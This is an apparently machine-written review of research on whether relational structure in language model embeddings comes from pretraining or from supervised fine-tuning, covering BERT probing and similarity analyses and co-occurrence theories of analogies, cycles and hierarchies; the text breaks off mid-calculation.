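# Does relational structure in language model embeddings come from language modelling or from task-specific supervision?

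## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. The model represents each word or passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that one can treat as a point in a space of several hundred dimensions or more. Words with similar meanings tend to lie near each other in that space. Researchers disagree about whether the space is also organized by relations between words, such as the link between a part and its whole. They also disagree about whether any such organization comes from learning to predict words or from later training on examples that people have labelled with the relation.

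A person sorting the word pairs (wheel, car), (finger, hand), (dog, animal) and (stove, cooking) would probably put the first two together, because a wheel is part of a car and a finger is part of a hand, though wheels and fingers have little else in common. The other two pairs have different relations, since a dog is a kind of animal and a stove is for cooking. A model trained only on text might also group (wheel, car) with (finger, hand), but it could just as easily place one among vehicle words and the other among body words, because those words often appear together in text.

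### Relations and the text that carries them

A relation is a type of link that many pairs share. Knowledge bases, which are databases of facts about the world, store each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object (Safavi and Koutra, 2021, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*). An example is (wheel, part of, car), where the order matters because a car is not part of a wheel. Relations can be defined broadly or narrowly. *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (Gawin, 2025) uses three broad classes: part-whole, kind-of (which includes definitions and contrasts) and functional (which includes uses, causes and capabilities).

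Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict words in ordinary text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a model of the same name to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. They chose 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random for prediction and replaced most of these with a marker for "missing". Because the marker never appears when people later use the model, they replaced one in ten of the chosen tokens with a random word instead and left another one in ten unchanged. The training text was about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. They also trained BERT to tell whether one sentence had followed another in the source.

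Models of the GPT family predict the next word from the words to its left. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern its computation, to make the following sum small:

L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and P is the probability the model assigned to it in advance. The sum shrinks as the model assigns higher probability to the tokens that come next.

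Neither exercise comes with labels for relations, but the text is full of evidence about them. Safavi and Koutra point out that corpora such as Wikipedia contain many statements of the sort found in a knowledge base. To fill the gap in "a wheel is part of a ___", a model needs much the same fact that a labelled triple would give it. So when people say that a model had no supervision on relations, they mean that nobody labelled the relations, though the model may have been trained on thousands of sentences that state them.

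### Embeddings, layers and fine-tuning

The older kind of embedding is static, meaning that each word has one vector wherever it occurs, so "bank" the lender and "bank" the riverside share one. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, described two ways to learn such vectors, which became known as word2vec. In one, a simple model uses a word to predict the words around it, up to ten places away in their experiments. In the other, the model uses the surrounding words to predict the word in the middle. The vectors are kept after this training ends.

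BERT and GPT produce contextual embeddings, which change with the surrounding text. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, gives the example of "dog" in a sentence about a dog on a road and one about a dog that wants bacon. A static method gives "dog" the same vector in both sentences, while a contextual model gives it different ones. In BERT, GPT-2 and an older model called ELMo, Ethayarajh found that a single fixed vector would account for less than 5% of the variation among a word's contextual vectors, on average.

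Context enters step by step. BERT and GPT are transformers, a design that passes the text through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the process as a running vector for each token, to which every layer adds something:

vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + output of a small network

The attention part has several attention heads that work in parallel. For every position in the text, each head assigns weights to the other positions available to it and brings in a weighted mixture of their information. The small network then transforms each position separately. The heads and the network each add their output to the running vector, so a researcher can isolate what a single head contributed. The smaller of the two original BERT models has 12 layers of 12 heads each, and its vectors have 768 numbers. Before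 the first layer, the vector for "dog" contains no information about the neighbouring words. Ethayarajh found that the vectors become more specific to their context in the upper layers.

"The embedding of (wheel, car)" therefore depends on how a researcher computes it. With static vectors, a researcher has to combine the two words' vectors, for instance by subtracting one from the other. With BERT, Gawin enters the two words with a separator between them and uses the vector at a marker that BERT's format places at the start of every input. That vector is different at every layer, so two studies of the same model can examine quite different vectors.

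Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model, usually on labelled examples of one task. Devlin and colleagues add one output layer to the pretrained model, then adjust all the weights so that the model gives the right labels. For relations, the examples would be pairs labelled with their relation, such as (wheel, car) with "part-whole" and (dog, animal) with "kind-of". Devlin and colleagues report that fine-tuning for any result in their paper takes at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's AI processors. But because every weight can change, fine-tuning may rearrange the embeddings.

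### Emergent and inducible

Gawin has two useful terms for the possible origins of relational structure. Structure is emergent if it is present after pretraining alone. It is inducible if it is absent or disorganised after pretraining and appears once the model is trained on labelled relations.

"Emergent" also has a better-known meaning in this field. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Their examples include three-digit addition, at which the GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters (weights). Critics, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, argue that an all-or-nothing score such as exact match produces a sharp jump where a smoother measure shows steady improvement. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large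 Language Models and Emergence*, find the word used both for sudden gains with scale and for capacities that nobody explicitly trained for. This report is concerned only with the second meaning, under which a very small model could have emergent relational structure and a very large one could lack it.

Emergence in this sense can also be partial. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, studied semantic roles (who did what to whom in a sentence) and put a number on it:

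E = (frozen − random) / (full − random)

"Full" is the task score after fine-tuning all the weights. "Frozen" is the score when the pretrained layers stay fixed and only the input vectors and a simple output layer learn the task. "Random" is the same as "frozen" except that the fixed layers come from a network that was never pretrained. A value near 1 means that pretraining had already supplied most of what the task needs, and a value near 0 means that it had supplied almost nothing. The largest model tested, still tiny by current standards, scored 0.47. Semantic roles are not relations between word pairs, so the figure does not apply to those relations, but it does show that structure can be partly emergent and partly inducible.

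### Three meanings of "relational structure"

Much of the disagreement comes from people using one phrase for three properties. A model can have one of them without the others, so each needs its own test.

A relation is *decodable* if a simple classifier, called a probe, can recover it from the embedding. For the opening pairs, a probe trained on (wheel, car) and many other labelled pairs would also label (finger, hand) correctly without having seen it. The researcher runs each labelled pair through the model with all weights frozen, keeps the resulting vector, and trains the probe on part of the collection. Gawin used 70% of the pairs for training and held back 30%. The usual probe is linear. For each relation, it learns one weight per number in the vector and adds up the weighted numbers, then picks the relation with the highest total. Its score is the share of held-back pairs it labels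 correctly. Researchers compare this score with chance, which is one in three for three equally common relations. Ethayarajh states the premise behind the method, which is that if a simple linear model can predict a property from the vectors, the vectors already encode it. As Barez and colleagues stress, whether the language model uses that information is a separate question. Answering it takes experiments that alter the vectors.

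Pairs are *clustered by relation* if those with the same relation lie nearer to each other than to the rest, with no classifier to help. Here (wheel, car) would have to be closer to (finger, hand) than to (dog, animal) or (stove, cooking). Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, a technique from neuroscience, gives this a score. In Gawin's version the distance between two vectors u and v is

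d(u, v) = 1 − cos(u, v)

where the cosine depends only on the angle between them, so that vectors pointing the same way have distance 0. The four opening pairs yield six such distances. Next to these goes a list of six ideal distances: 0 for (wheel, car) against (finger, hand), which share a relation, and 1 for the other five comparisons. The score is the Spearman correlation of the two lists, which measures how far they agree in rank order. It is near zero when distance and relation have no consistent connection, and it rises as same-relation pairs draw together and the others move apart.

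The remaining possibility is that the model applies a *consistent operation* that leads from subject to object. One procedure would take "wheel" to "car" and "finger" to "hand", and a different one would take "dog" to "animal". The simplest candidate is the addition of a fixed vector r, so that

car ≈ wheel + r and hand ≈ finger + r

We can test for an operation by supplying the subject and checking whether this produces the right object. To check whether a contextual model produces the object at all, researchers often give it a sentence with a gap, which Safavi and Koutra call a cloze prompt.

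An operation can be perfectly regular even when the vectors for the pairs are far apart. If a researcher represents each pair by placing its two word vectors end to end, and both equations above hold exactly, the vectors for (wheel, car) and (finger, hand) differ by (wheel − finger) in both halves. The pairs are therefore far apart whenever wheel and finger are. A test for clusters could miss the relation, but subtracting subject from object would reveal it, because the result is the same for both pairs.

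### From word vectors to BERT

The debate goes back to 2013 and fixed word vectors. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) took word vectors from a network trained only to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news, with no training on analogies. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", they computed b − a + c and looked for the word whose vector had the highest cosine with the result. King − man + woman was very close to queen. On 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, such as "see" to "saw", the best vectors gave the right word almost 40% of the time, while guessing would be right a small fraction of 1% of the time.

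There was less evidence for relations like those in the opening pairs. The same paper also tested its vectors on a benchmark with 79 narrowly defined relations, including kind-of pairs such as clothing and shirt, in which a system has to rank word pairs by how well they fit a relation. The best vectors reached a rank correlation of 0.275 with the reference ranking, which beat the previous best system's 0.230 but is still weak. The word2vec test set of Mikolov and colleagues had five kinds of semantic question: two on capital cities, and one each on currencies, cities within American states, and male and female terms. None of them tests what a thing is a kind of or what it is for.

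*Inducing Relational Knowledge from BERT* (Bouraoui, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert, 2020) tested whether BERT holds more relational knowledge than word vectors do. The method collects Wikipedia sentences that mention known pairs of a relation, keeps those that work best as templates, and trains BERT to judge whether a new pair fits them. BERT did better than word vectors on encyclopedic and commonsense relations. For objects and their usual locations, its F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall, out of 100) was 54.2, against 28.1 for the better overall of the two word-vector methods. On part-whole and kind-of relations, BERT and word vectors scored about the same, though BERT did much worse on one of the test sets. Because the method fine-tunes BERT on examples of each relation, these scores don't show how much of the knowledge came from pretraining and how much from the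 examples. A year later, Safavi and Koutra still found broad disagreement about what pretrained models know, which they attributed partly to each study setting its own standard for what a model should know.

The question has three proposed answers. The first is that supervision creates the structure. On this view, pretraining leaves signals that a probe can detect, but pairs become organised by relation only after training on labelled relations, as Gawin concluded for BERT. The second is that text statistics produce the structure, because words in different relations occur together in different patterns and a model that fits those patterns acquires their structure. The third is that pretraining produces the structure in a form that simple distance measures can miss, and supervision makes it explicit.

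## The case that supervision creates the structure

The main evidence that supervision creates relational structure comes from Gawin's study of BERT, which compared the model before and after fine-tuning on labelled relations. Gawin asked whether BERT has relational schemata, a term psychologists use for mental templates that capture a type of relation regardless of which things it relates. A person with a part-whole schema, for example, can apply it to a wheel and a car or to a chapter and a book.

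### The experiment

Gawin drew the pairs from ConceptNet, a large public database of common-sense facts that labels each pair with a relation. The study used nine of these relations, with 400 pairs for each, and grouped the relations into three classes of 1,200 pairs each. The table gives the F1 score for each class before and after fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Class | ConceptNet labels | F1, pretrained | F1, fine-tuned |
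|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomic (kind-of) | is-a, defined-as, distinct-from | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Mereological (part-whole) | part-of, has-a, made-of | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Functional | used-for, causes, capable-of | 0.84 | 0.94 |

Gawin used the smaller BERT model, with about 2,500 pairs for training and 1,100 for testing. A probe predicted the class from the pretrained model's vectors, while the fine-tuned model predicted it with its own output layer.

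The probe was right about 79% of the test pairs, and the fine-tuned model about 90%. Gawin also reports Cohen's kappa, which adjusts accuracy for lucky guesses:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of correct answers and c is the share expected by chance, about one in three. The pretrained model scored 0.68 and the fine-tuned model 0.85. Judged by accuracy alone, most of the improvement over chance came from pretraining.

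The similarity analysis gave a very different result. In the pretrained model, the Spearman correlation between the actual distances and the ideal ones was 0.04, so two part-whole pairs were hardly any closer together than a part-whole pair and a functional pair. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.77, close to the maximum of about 0.82 for three equal classes. Even a perfect arrangement could not reach 1, because the ideal distances are all 0 or 1 while the real ones take many values.

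Gawin repeated this analysis at every layer of the fine-tuned model. The score starts to climb steeply at layer 5, passes 0.7 by layer 8 and stays above 0.75 from layer 9 to the last layer, 12. Plots made with UMAP, which flattens high-dimensional data onto a plane while trying to keep neighbours together, agree with the scores. Before fine-tuning, the three classes lie on top of one another. Afterwards they form visible groups with some overlap, and the functional pairs split into two separate clusters. Gawin finds the split intriguing but doesn't explain it. The plot colours the points only by class, so it is hard to tell whether the two clusters follow the narrower labels, such as used-for and causes.

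As a control, Gawin shuffled the labels among the pairs and retrained the probe. Accuracy fell from 79% to about one in three, so the probe could not reach 79% with arbitrary labels. But the drop doesn't show that the probe used relations rather than shortcuts based on single words. If words for activities, such as "cooking", appear mostly in functional pairs, a probe can learn to label any pair containing one as "functional". Shuffling removes that cue too, so accuracy would fall in either case.

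The probe may have used this shortcut, because Gawin reports that the training and test sets shared no pairs but does not say whether they shared words. A probe could have been trained on (wheel, car) and then tested on (wheel, bicycle). *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on BERT by Ravichander and colleagues that suggests how much this can matter. The probe in that experiment judged whether one word named a broader category that included the other. It was right more than 90% of the time when the narrower word had appeared in training, but less than 60% when both words were new. Gawin's 79% may therefore overstate how much relational information the pretrained model holds, and the 90% for the fine-tuned model may be too high for the same reason.

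### From the scores to the conclusion

Gawin's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system can give correct answers without having the organized knowledge that would normally explain them. Correct answers are performance, and the organized knowledge is competence.
2. Classification accuracy measures performance. Competence would show up as pairs clustered by relation.
3. Pretrained BERT classifies relations well, but its pairs don't cluster by relation. It has performance without competence.
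4. After fine-tuning on labelled relations, the pairs do cluster.
5. So relational schemata do not emerge from pretraining, but supervision can induce them.

The distinction in the first step comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1965 separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from their use of it. Chomsky was usually concerned with people who know the grammar but still make slips, while Gawin is interested in the reverse case, where the output is right but the knowledge is missing. On this view, BERT recognises (wheel, car) as part-whole because it has picked up statistical patterns in how the two words occur in text, and such co-occurrence provides what Gawin calls "a substrate, but not a scaffold".

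Gawin therefore predicts that models trained only on co-occurrence will probably fail at tasks that need relational structure, such as analogy and causal reasoning. The study didn't test any of these tasks.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. A probe can succeed even when a similarity score is close to zero, because the probe can pick out a few informative directions while the cosine takes in all of them. If relational knowledge can exist in a form other than clusters, a score of 0.04 doesn't show that the knowledge is missing. The fourth step is not very surprising, since fine-tuning trains the model to make the three classes easy to separate.

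The whole case also rests on one small model from 2018, and the paper leaves out some relevant details. Gawin describes running the similarity analysis on all layers of both models, but gives layer-by-layer results only for the fine-tuned one. The pretrained model gets a single score of 0.04, so we can't tell whether one of its middle layers does better. Gawin also doesn't say whether the similarity analysis used only the held-back pairs. If it included the training pairs, part of the 0.77 reflects how well BERT fitted examples whose labels it had already been given, which would be much weaker evidence of a general schema.

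### The background in psychology

Gawin's idea of a schema goes back to the psychologist Dedre Gentner. In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), Gentner distinguished attributes, which describe one thing, from relations, which connect two or more. People who hear that an atom is like the solar system conclude that electrons revolve around the nucleus as planets revolve around the sun, not that the nucleus is yellow and hot. Gentner's theory explains this with three rules: people drop attributes, try to keep relations, and prefer relations that belong to a connected system. They carry "more massive than" over from the sun to the nucleus because it helps to explain why one body orbits another, but they drop "hotter than" because it plays no part in that explanation.

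Gentner and Kurtz (2004), in *Relational Categories*, extended the idea to categories. Members of an ordinary category such as tulips resemble one another, but members of a relational category such as "bridge" need only connect two things, such as river banks or generations. People find relational categories harder to work with. When Gentner and Kurtz asked adults to list as many members of a category as they could in four minutes, the adults listed an average of 23 for ordinary categories such as fruit and 14 for relational ones such as barrier. Gawin tests BERT for relational groupings like these.

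However, Gentner wrote in the 1983 paper that multidimensional spaces handle attributes well but are "extremely limited in their ability to express relations between objects", which fits poorly with the test. The spaces she was discussing were much simpler than BERT's, and BERT's vector represents a pair instead of a single concept. Even so, in the theory behind Gawin's notion of a schema, relations are structures with slots for particular things. The theory gives no reason to expect that someone who has such a structure will also store its instances close together.

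People may not store them that way either. In the encyclopedia entry *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) recounts findings that people often fail to recall a relevant earlier case, and that the cases they do recall tend to share surface features with the present one more than relational structure. Other researchers later disputed these findings. If they hold, adults who reason well about relations might still do badly on a test of whether related cases come to mind together, so "competence" may be the wrong word for what Gawin measured.

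Gawin also presents the results as support for Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 argument that neural networks have trouble representing structured thoughts. They pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and that nothing in the design of a network guarantees this. Gawin's findings match this argument only loosely. BERT was the same kind of network before and after fine-tuning, so the jump from 0.04 to 0.77 is evidence only about training. The task also did not depend on which concept played which role. ConceptNet would label (wheel, car) part-of and (car, wheel) has-a, and both labels belong to the mereological class, so a model could get a perfect score without distinguishing the part from the whole.

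### The parallel with children

Gawin argues that children don't form relational categories from passive exposure either. On this account, they need repeated examples, directed attention and explicit framing of the task, and fine-tuning gives BERT something similar. Gentner and Kurtz offer a good deal of evidence that children learn such categories late. Four-year-olds tend to think of an island as a place with sand and palm trees, and only later learn that it is land surrounded by water. When experimenters told three-and-a-half-year-olds that a doll was a "blicket" because it was riding in a car, they tended to apply the word to a similar-looking doll rather than to another doll in a vehicle.

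The experiments on what helps children are harder to reconcile with Gawin's conclusion. In one by Kotovsky and Gentner, four-year-olds had to choose which of two patterns best matched a third. They did well when the third pattern and its match both varied in size, as when both were little-big-little. When one varied in size and the other in shading, they chose at random, apparently seeing nothing in common between little-big-little and light-dark-light. Another group saw the same sixteen problems with the easy ones first and could then solve the hard ones. Nobody told them whether their answers were right. Only the order of the examples helped them, whereas fine-tuning gives BERT the correct label for some 2,500 pairs. This comparison suggests that arranging unlabelled text better might also produce relational structure. Gawin does suggest trying curriculum learning, which presents training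 examples in a planned order.

Two other studies in Gentner and Kurtz's review come closer to supervision. Kloos and Sloutsky had people learn invented categories either by observing many members or from an explicit rule. People who only observed members learned the relational categories extremely poorly, while those given a rule learned them better than they learned ordinary categories. Gentner and Klibanoff showed children pictures and told them that a knife is "the blick" for a watermelon and an ax is the blick for a tree, then asked for the blick for a piece of paper, which was scissors. Four- and six-year-olds did better with the new word than without it, but they were well above chance even without it. Three-year-olds failed either way.

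Much younger children can apparently learn from comparison alone. A 2018 paper by Anderson, Chang, Hespos and Gentner is titled *Comparison within pairs promotes analogical abstraction in three-month-olds*, and infants that young can't be relying on names for relations. The developmental evidence supports the claim that guidance helps people notice relations, but it doesn't show that the guidance must be labelled answers.

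### A model that falls back on "is a"

Before the BERT study, Gawin, Sun and Kejriwal (2025), in *Navigating Semantic Relations*, questioned a newer model about relations directly. The model was gpt-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. They took 100 random English pairs for each ConceptNet relation and asked the model to identify the relation in two ways.

One set of prompts gave the model the name and definition of every relation and asked it to rank the most likely ones for a pair. Its scores were about the same whether it listed three, five or ten relations, but dropped sharply when it could list only one. For most pairs, the model did not rank the correct relation first.

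In the other set of prompts, Gawin and colleagues hid the relations' names so that the model couldn't simply recite ConceptNet entries it might have memorized. Each relation appeared as "Relation 1", "Relation 2" and so on, with a few example pairs, and the model had to decide which relation a new pair belonged to. When it chose among all the relations, kappa was 0.094, barely better than guessing. Kappa rose to 0.385 with only five options, one of them correct. The most common error was choosing is-a, which the model gave more often than the correct answer for 13 relations. This confusion largely disappeared with five options.

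In the BERT paper, Gawin takes the habit as a sign that language models rely on surface cues, perhaps because is-a relations are overrepresented in their training text. That may be right, but another possible explanation is that the model was marked wrong for defensible answers, because ConceptNet records only some of the relations that hold between two things and its categories overlap. Gawin and colleagues also compare the model unfavourably with human common sense without reporting how people perform on the same questions. The kappa of 0.094 isn't comparable with the 0.68 for pretrained BERT, because the BERT probe was trained on thousands of labelled pairs and had only three broad classes.

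### Tests on larger models

Gawin calls for similar studies of newer models such as LLaMA and Gemma, and asks whether relational structure emerges with scale. Gawin posted the BERT paper in June 2025, and nobody appears to have published a reply or a direct replication since.

A larger model doesn't necessarily gain more from supervision. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment by Petersen and van der Plas in which the smaller BERT model got better at identifying analogies after fine-tuning on a small set of examples, while the larger BERT model failed to learn. Gawin's training set was fairly small too, so a bigger model might need more data to show the same jump in clustering.

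On pretrained models, the closest follow-up is the work of Cao and colleagues, who tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, ModernBERT (a recent relative of BERT) and two others. They used nouns from a corpus whose words carry hand-assigned senses, and looked at six relations plus a class of unrelated pairs. Their probe learns a matrix W for each relation r and scores a pair of words by

score = eᵀ W v

where e and v are the vectors of the two words. The relation with the highest score is the probe's answer. No word appeared in both training and test pairs, and Cao and colleagues left out pairs that occurred in the same sentence. They also trained an identical probe on random vectors and subtracted its score, so that what remained reflected the language model.

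With these precautions the scores were low. LLaMA did best on kind-of and part-whole relations, with F1 scores 0.21 to 0.27 above the random control, compared with 0.15 to 0.23 for ModernBERT and 0.12 to 0.14 for static word vectors. Cao and colleagues also checked whether the probe gave the reverse relation when they swapped the two words, which is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. On this check, LLaMA scored only 0.07 above the control for part-whole relations. Cao and colleagues conclude that learning how words are distributed in text does not guarantee learning the relations between them.

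This is probably the best independent support for Gawin's view, and it suggests that Gawin may have given pretraining too much credit. But it supports only half of that view, because Cao and colleagues did not fine-tune any of the models on relations. Their probe also can't detect nonlinear patterns. LLaMA's lead may not be due to its size, because the models also differ in training data and training method.

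In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result with a similarity analysis that needs no training on relation labels. They compared pairs of subjects that are far apart in meaning but parallel in structure, such as words for states of water and temperatures in Celsius. They computed a vector for each concept from 72 prompts, then subtracted one vector from another to get what they call a move. For example, the move from icy water to boiling water corresponds to the move from 1 °C to 100 °C. If the model organizes both subjects in the same way, water moves that resemble each other should correspond to temperature moves that also resemble each other.

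In a small Gemma model, the pattern of similarity among water words had a correlation of 0.62 with the pattern among temperatures. The average was 0.31 when Cowley and colleagues matched the water words with the wrong temperatures. The prompts for the water words never mentioned numerical temperatures. Three metaphors, such as argument as war, gave similar results, though the result for ideas as food was fragile. The main findings also held in two models with 32 billion parameters. The method worked poorly for professions. Doctor, patient and clinic should correspond to lawyer, client and law firm, but only 2 of 10 pairs of professions clearly matched in this way.

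The corresponding moves pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.07. A test that relies on them lying close together, as Gawin's does for word pairs, would have found almost nothing. The models had already been trained to follow instructions, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. But Cowley and colleagues found the parallel structure without fine-tuning the models on labelled relations.

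## The case that text statistics produce the structure

The second answer is that co-occurrence is already organized, because words that share a trait, a season or a category appear in similar contexts. Gawin, by contrast, treated co-occurrence as material that only supervision can organize. Since 2025, three papers have derived the shapes that co-occurrence should produce for analogies, for ordered concepts such as months, and for hierarchies of categories. They share an author, Matthieu Wyart, and much of their mathematics, so they are closer to one line of evidence than to three.

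### How counts become coordinates

All three papers start by counting how often words occur near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, did this for English Wikipedia, looking up to 16 words to either side and giving closer pairs more weight. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j co-occur, and let Pᵢ be the overall probability of word i. The matrix they work with, M*, has one entry for each pair of words:

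M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

The product PᵢPⱼ is the rate at which the two words would co-occur by chance. The entry is 0 if they co-occur exactly that often, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −1 if they do so a third as often. The entry always lies between −2 and 2. For pairs near the chance rate, it almost equals log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ), an older measure called pointwise mutual information (PMI).

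An earlier paper by Karkada and others showed that training word2vec, which never computes M*, has roughly the same effect as solving a simpler problem. That problem is to choose a vector for each word so that the dot product of any two vectors (multiply the matching numbers and add them up) is as close as possible to the entry for those two words in M*.

The best solution uses the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector gives each word a number, and together these numbers form a pattern with a special property. Suppose we replace each word's number with a weighted sum of all the words' numbers, using that word's row of M* as the weights. For most patterns this would produce a different pattern. For an eigenvector it produces the same one, multiplied by a constant λ, the eigenvalue. A word's coordinate on one dimension of the embedding is then

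coordinate = (the word's number in the pattern) × √λ

An embedding with 300 dimensions keeps the 300 patterns with the largest eigenvalues. So anyone who can work out the leading patterns from a text's statistics can predict, before any training, how the embedding will arrange the words.

### Analogies

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why the vector king − man + woman is close to the vector for queen. The paper describes each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female, and assumes that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others.

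Suppose that two words that agree on royalty co-occur 1.5 times as often as chance and two that disagree 0.5 times as often, and that the factors for gender are 1.2 and 0.8. King and queen agree on royalty but not on gender, so their ratio is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. King and woman disagree on both, so theirs is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums. In the simplest version, where each attribute divides the vocabulary evenly, this gives

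PMI(i, j) = constant + γ₁a₁(i)a₁(j) + γ₂a₂(i)a₂(j) + …

Here a₁(i) is +1 if word i has the first attribute and −1 if it doesn't, and γ₁ is larger the more that attribute affects co-occurrence. Apart from the constant, which is the same for every word, vectors with one coordinate per attribute reproduce this sum exactly:

- king = (√γ₁, −√γ₂)
- man = (−√γ₁, −√γ₂)
- woman = (−√γ₁, √γ₂)
- queen = (√γ₁, √γ₂)

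King − man + woman equals (√γ₁, √γ₂), the vector for queen. If the embedding fits the raw ratios instead of their logarithms, some dimensions encode products of attributes, which spoils the parallelogram. On Wikipedia text, too, Korchinski and colleagues found that vectors built from the logarithms solved more analogies.

Chiang and others showed in 2020 that analogies survive even after one deletes every sentence in which partners such as "king" and "queen" appear together, so the analogies don't depend on writers often putting those words side by side. The attribute model explains why. With d binary attributes there are 2ᵈ possible words, and each has only one partner that differs from it in gender alone. Deleting the sentences that partners share therefore changes only one of the 2ᵈ entries in each row of the co-occurrence matrix. The disturbance grows like √(2ᵈ), while the leading eigenvalues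 grow like 2ᵈ, so in a large vocabulary the leading eigenvectors barely change. The position of "king" on the gender dimension comes almost entirely from its co-occurrence with thousands of words other than "queen".

Korchinski and colleagues tested whether analogies depend on the paired words appearing together, using Wikipedia text and the word2vec analogy test, which has 19,544 questions in 13 families. For each family, they removed the co-occurrences between the paired words, and accuracy hardly fell. In a simulation with 12 attributes, they also removed 85% of the possible words, and with them more than 97% of the co-occurrence table, then added noise to the rest. The analogies were still correct most of the time.

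The assumption of independent attributes is the model's weak point. It suits grammatical number or gender, where one feature changes and the rest of the meaning stays the same, but it suits the relations in Gawin's study much less well, because changing a single attribute doesn't turn "wheel" into "car" or "stove" into "cooking". The analogy test doesn't cover such relations, so it can't show whether the model extends to them.

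### Months, years and places

Yes-or-no attributes also can't describe the order of the months. For concepts like these, Karkada and colleagues instead assume a symmetry in which how often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and March should then co-occur at about the same relative rate as June and August. The Wikipedia counts fit this assumption well.

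If it held exactly, each row of the month-by-month table would be the row above it moved along by one place. The eigenvectors of any table like that are sine and cosine waves. Writing θ for a month's position in the year as an angle, with 30° between neighbours, its vector is proportional to

(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …)

The sizes a₁, a₂ and so on shrink as the waves get faster, because co-occurrence falls smoothly as months get further apart. The two largest dimensions are therefore a sine and a cosine that each complete one cycle a year, and together they place the months on a circle in calendar order.

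Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found kinks in it at the two world wars, because the many Wikipedia articles about those years break the symmetry. For American states, the leading patterns vary gradually across the map, which explains why a linear probe can recover latitude and longitude from a model's vectors.

Karkada and colleagues took a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words, deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another, and built 1,000-dimensional vectors from what was left. The months still formed a circle in calendar order. The rest of the vocabulary supplied the missing information, since "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more often with "August". The circle also appeared when the table held only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, but not when number words such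 as "one" and "seventeen", which have no season, replaced the seasonal words.

Circles, curves and maps like these also appear inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. "May" is also a verb, so its static vector is out of place, but in Gemma the prompt "The month of the year is May" resolves the ambiguity. However, some of Gemma's geometry comes from spelling. Gemma processes years one digit at a time, which gives 1735 and 1835 similar vectors for reasons unrelated to history. Karkada and colleagues also ran the deletion test only on word vectors, so they showed that the shapes match in Gemma but didn't test whether changing the text would change them.

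### Kind-of hierarchies

Hierarchy is the only one of the three types of structure that corresponds to a class in Gawin's study. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) takes its hierarchies from WordNet, a hand-built database that links each noun to broader ones, such as owl to bird and bird to animal. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them.

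They make two assumptions. One is that a pair's entry in M* depends only on this distance, apart from noise, which the theory ignores. The other is that the entry is positive and gets smaller as the distance grows. On average, both hold well on Wikipedia. The decline is close to exponential, and Nava and Wyart fitted it with

f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

The table applies this to a small tree in which *organism* divides into *plant* and *animal*, *plant* into *flower* and *tree*, and *animal* into *bird* and *fish*. The last column converts each value back into a ratio to chance.

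| Links apart | Example | f(d) | Co-occurrence, as a multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird, bird | 1.967 | 120 |
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.572 | 1.8 |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.166 | 1.18 |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.048 | 1.05 |
| 4 | bird, flower | 0.014 | 1.01 |

The differences beyond the first link are tiny, but they are enough to arrange the words as a tree. Nava and Wyart proved two theorems about trees in which every word above the bottom level has two branches of equal size. According to the first, one can choose the eigenvectors so that each either gives the same number to all words on the same level, or contrasts the two branches below a single word and is zero everywhere else. This is because the tree is symmetric, so swapping the plant and animal branches leaves every distance unchanged.

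The second theorem ranks the patterns by eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a pattern by level in which every number has the same sign. Among the contrasts, broad ones rank above narrow ones, so the split between plants and animals comes before the split between birds and fish.

### The organism tree, worked through

With seven words we can check this by hand. The easiest pattern is the narrow contrast that gives *bird* +1, *fish* −1 and every other word 0. Applying M*, the new value at *bird* is

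f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80

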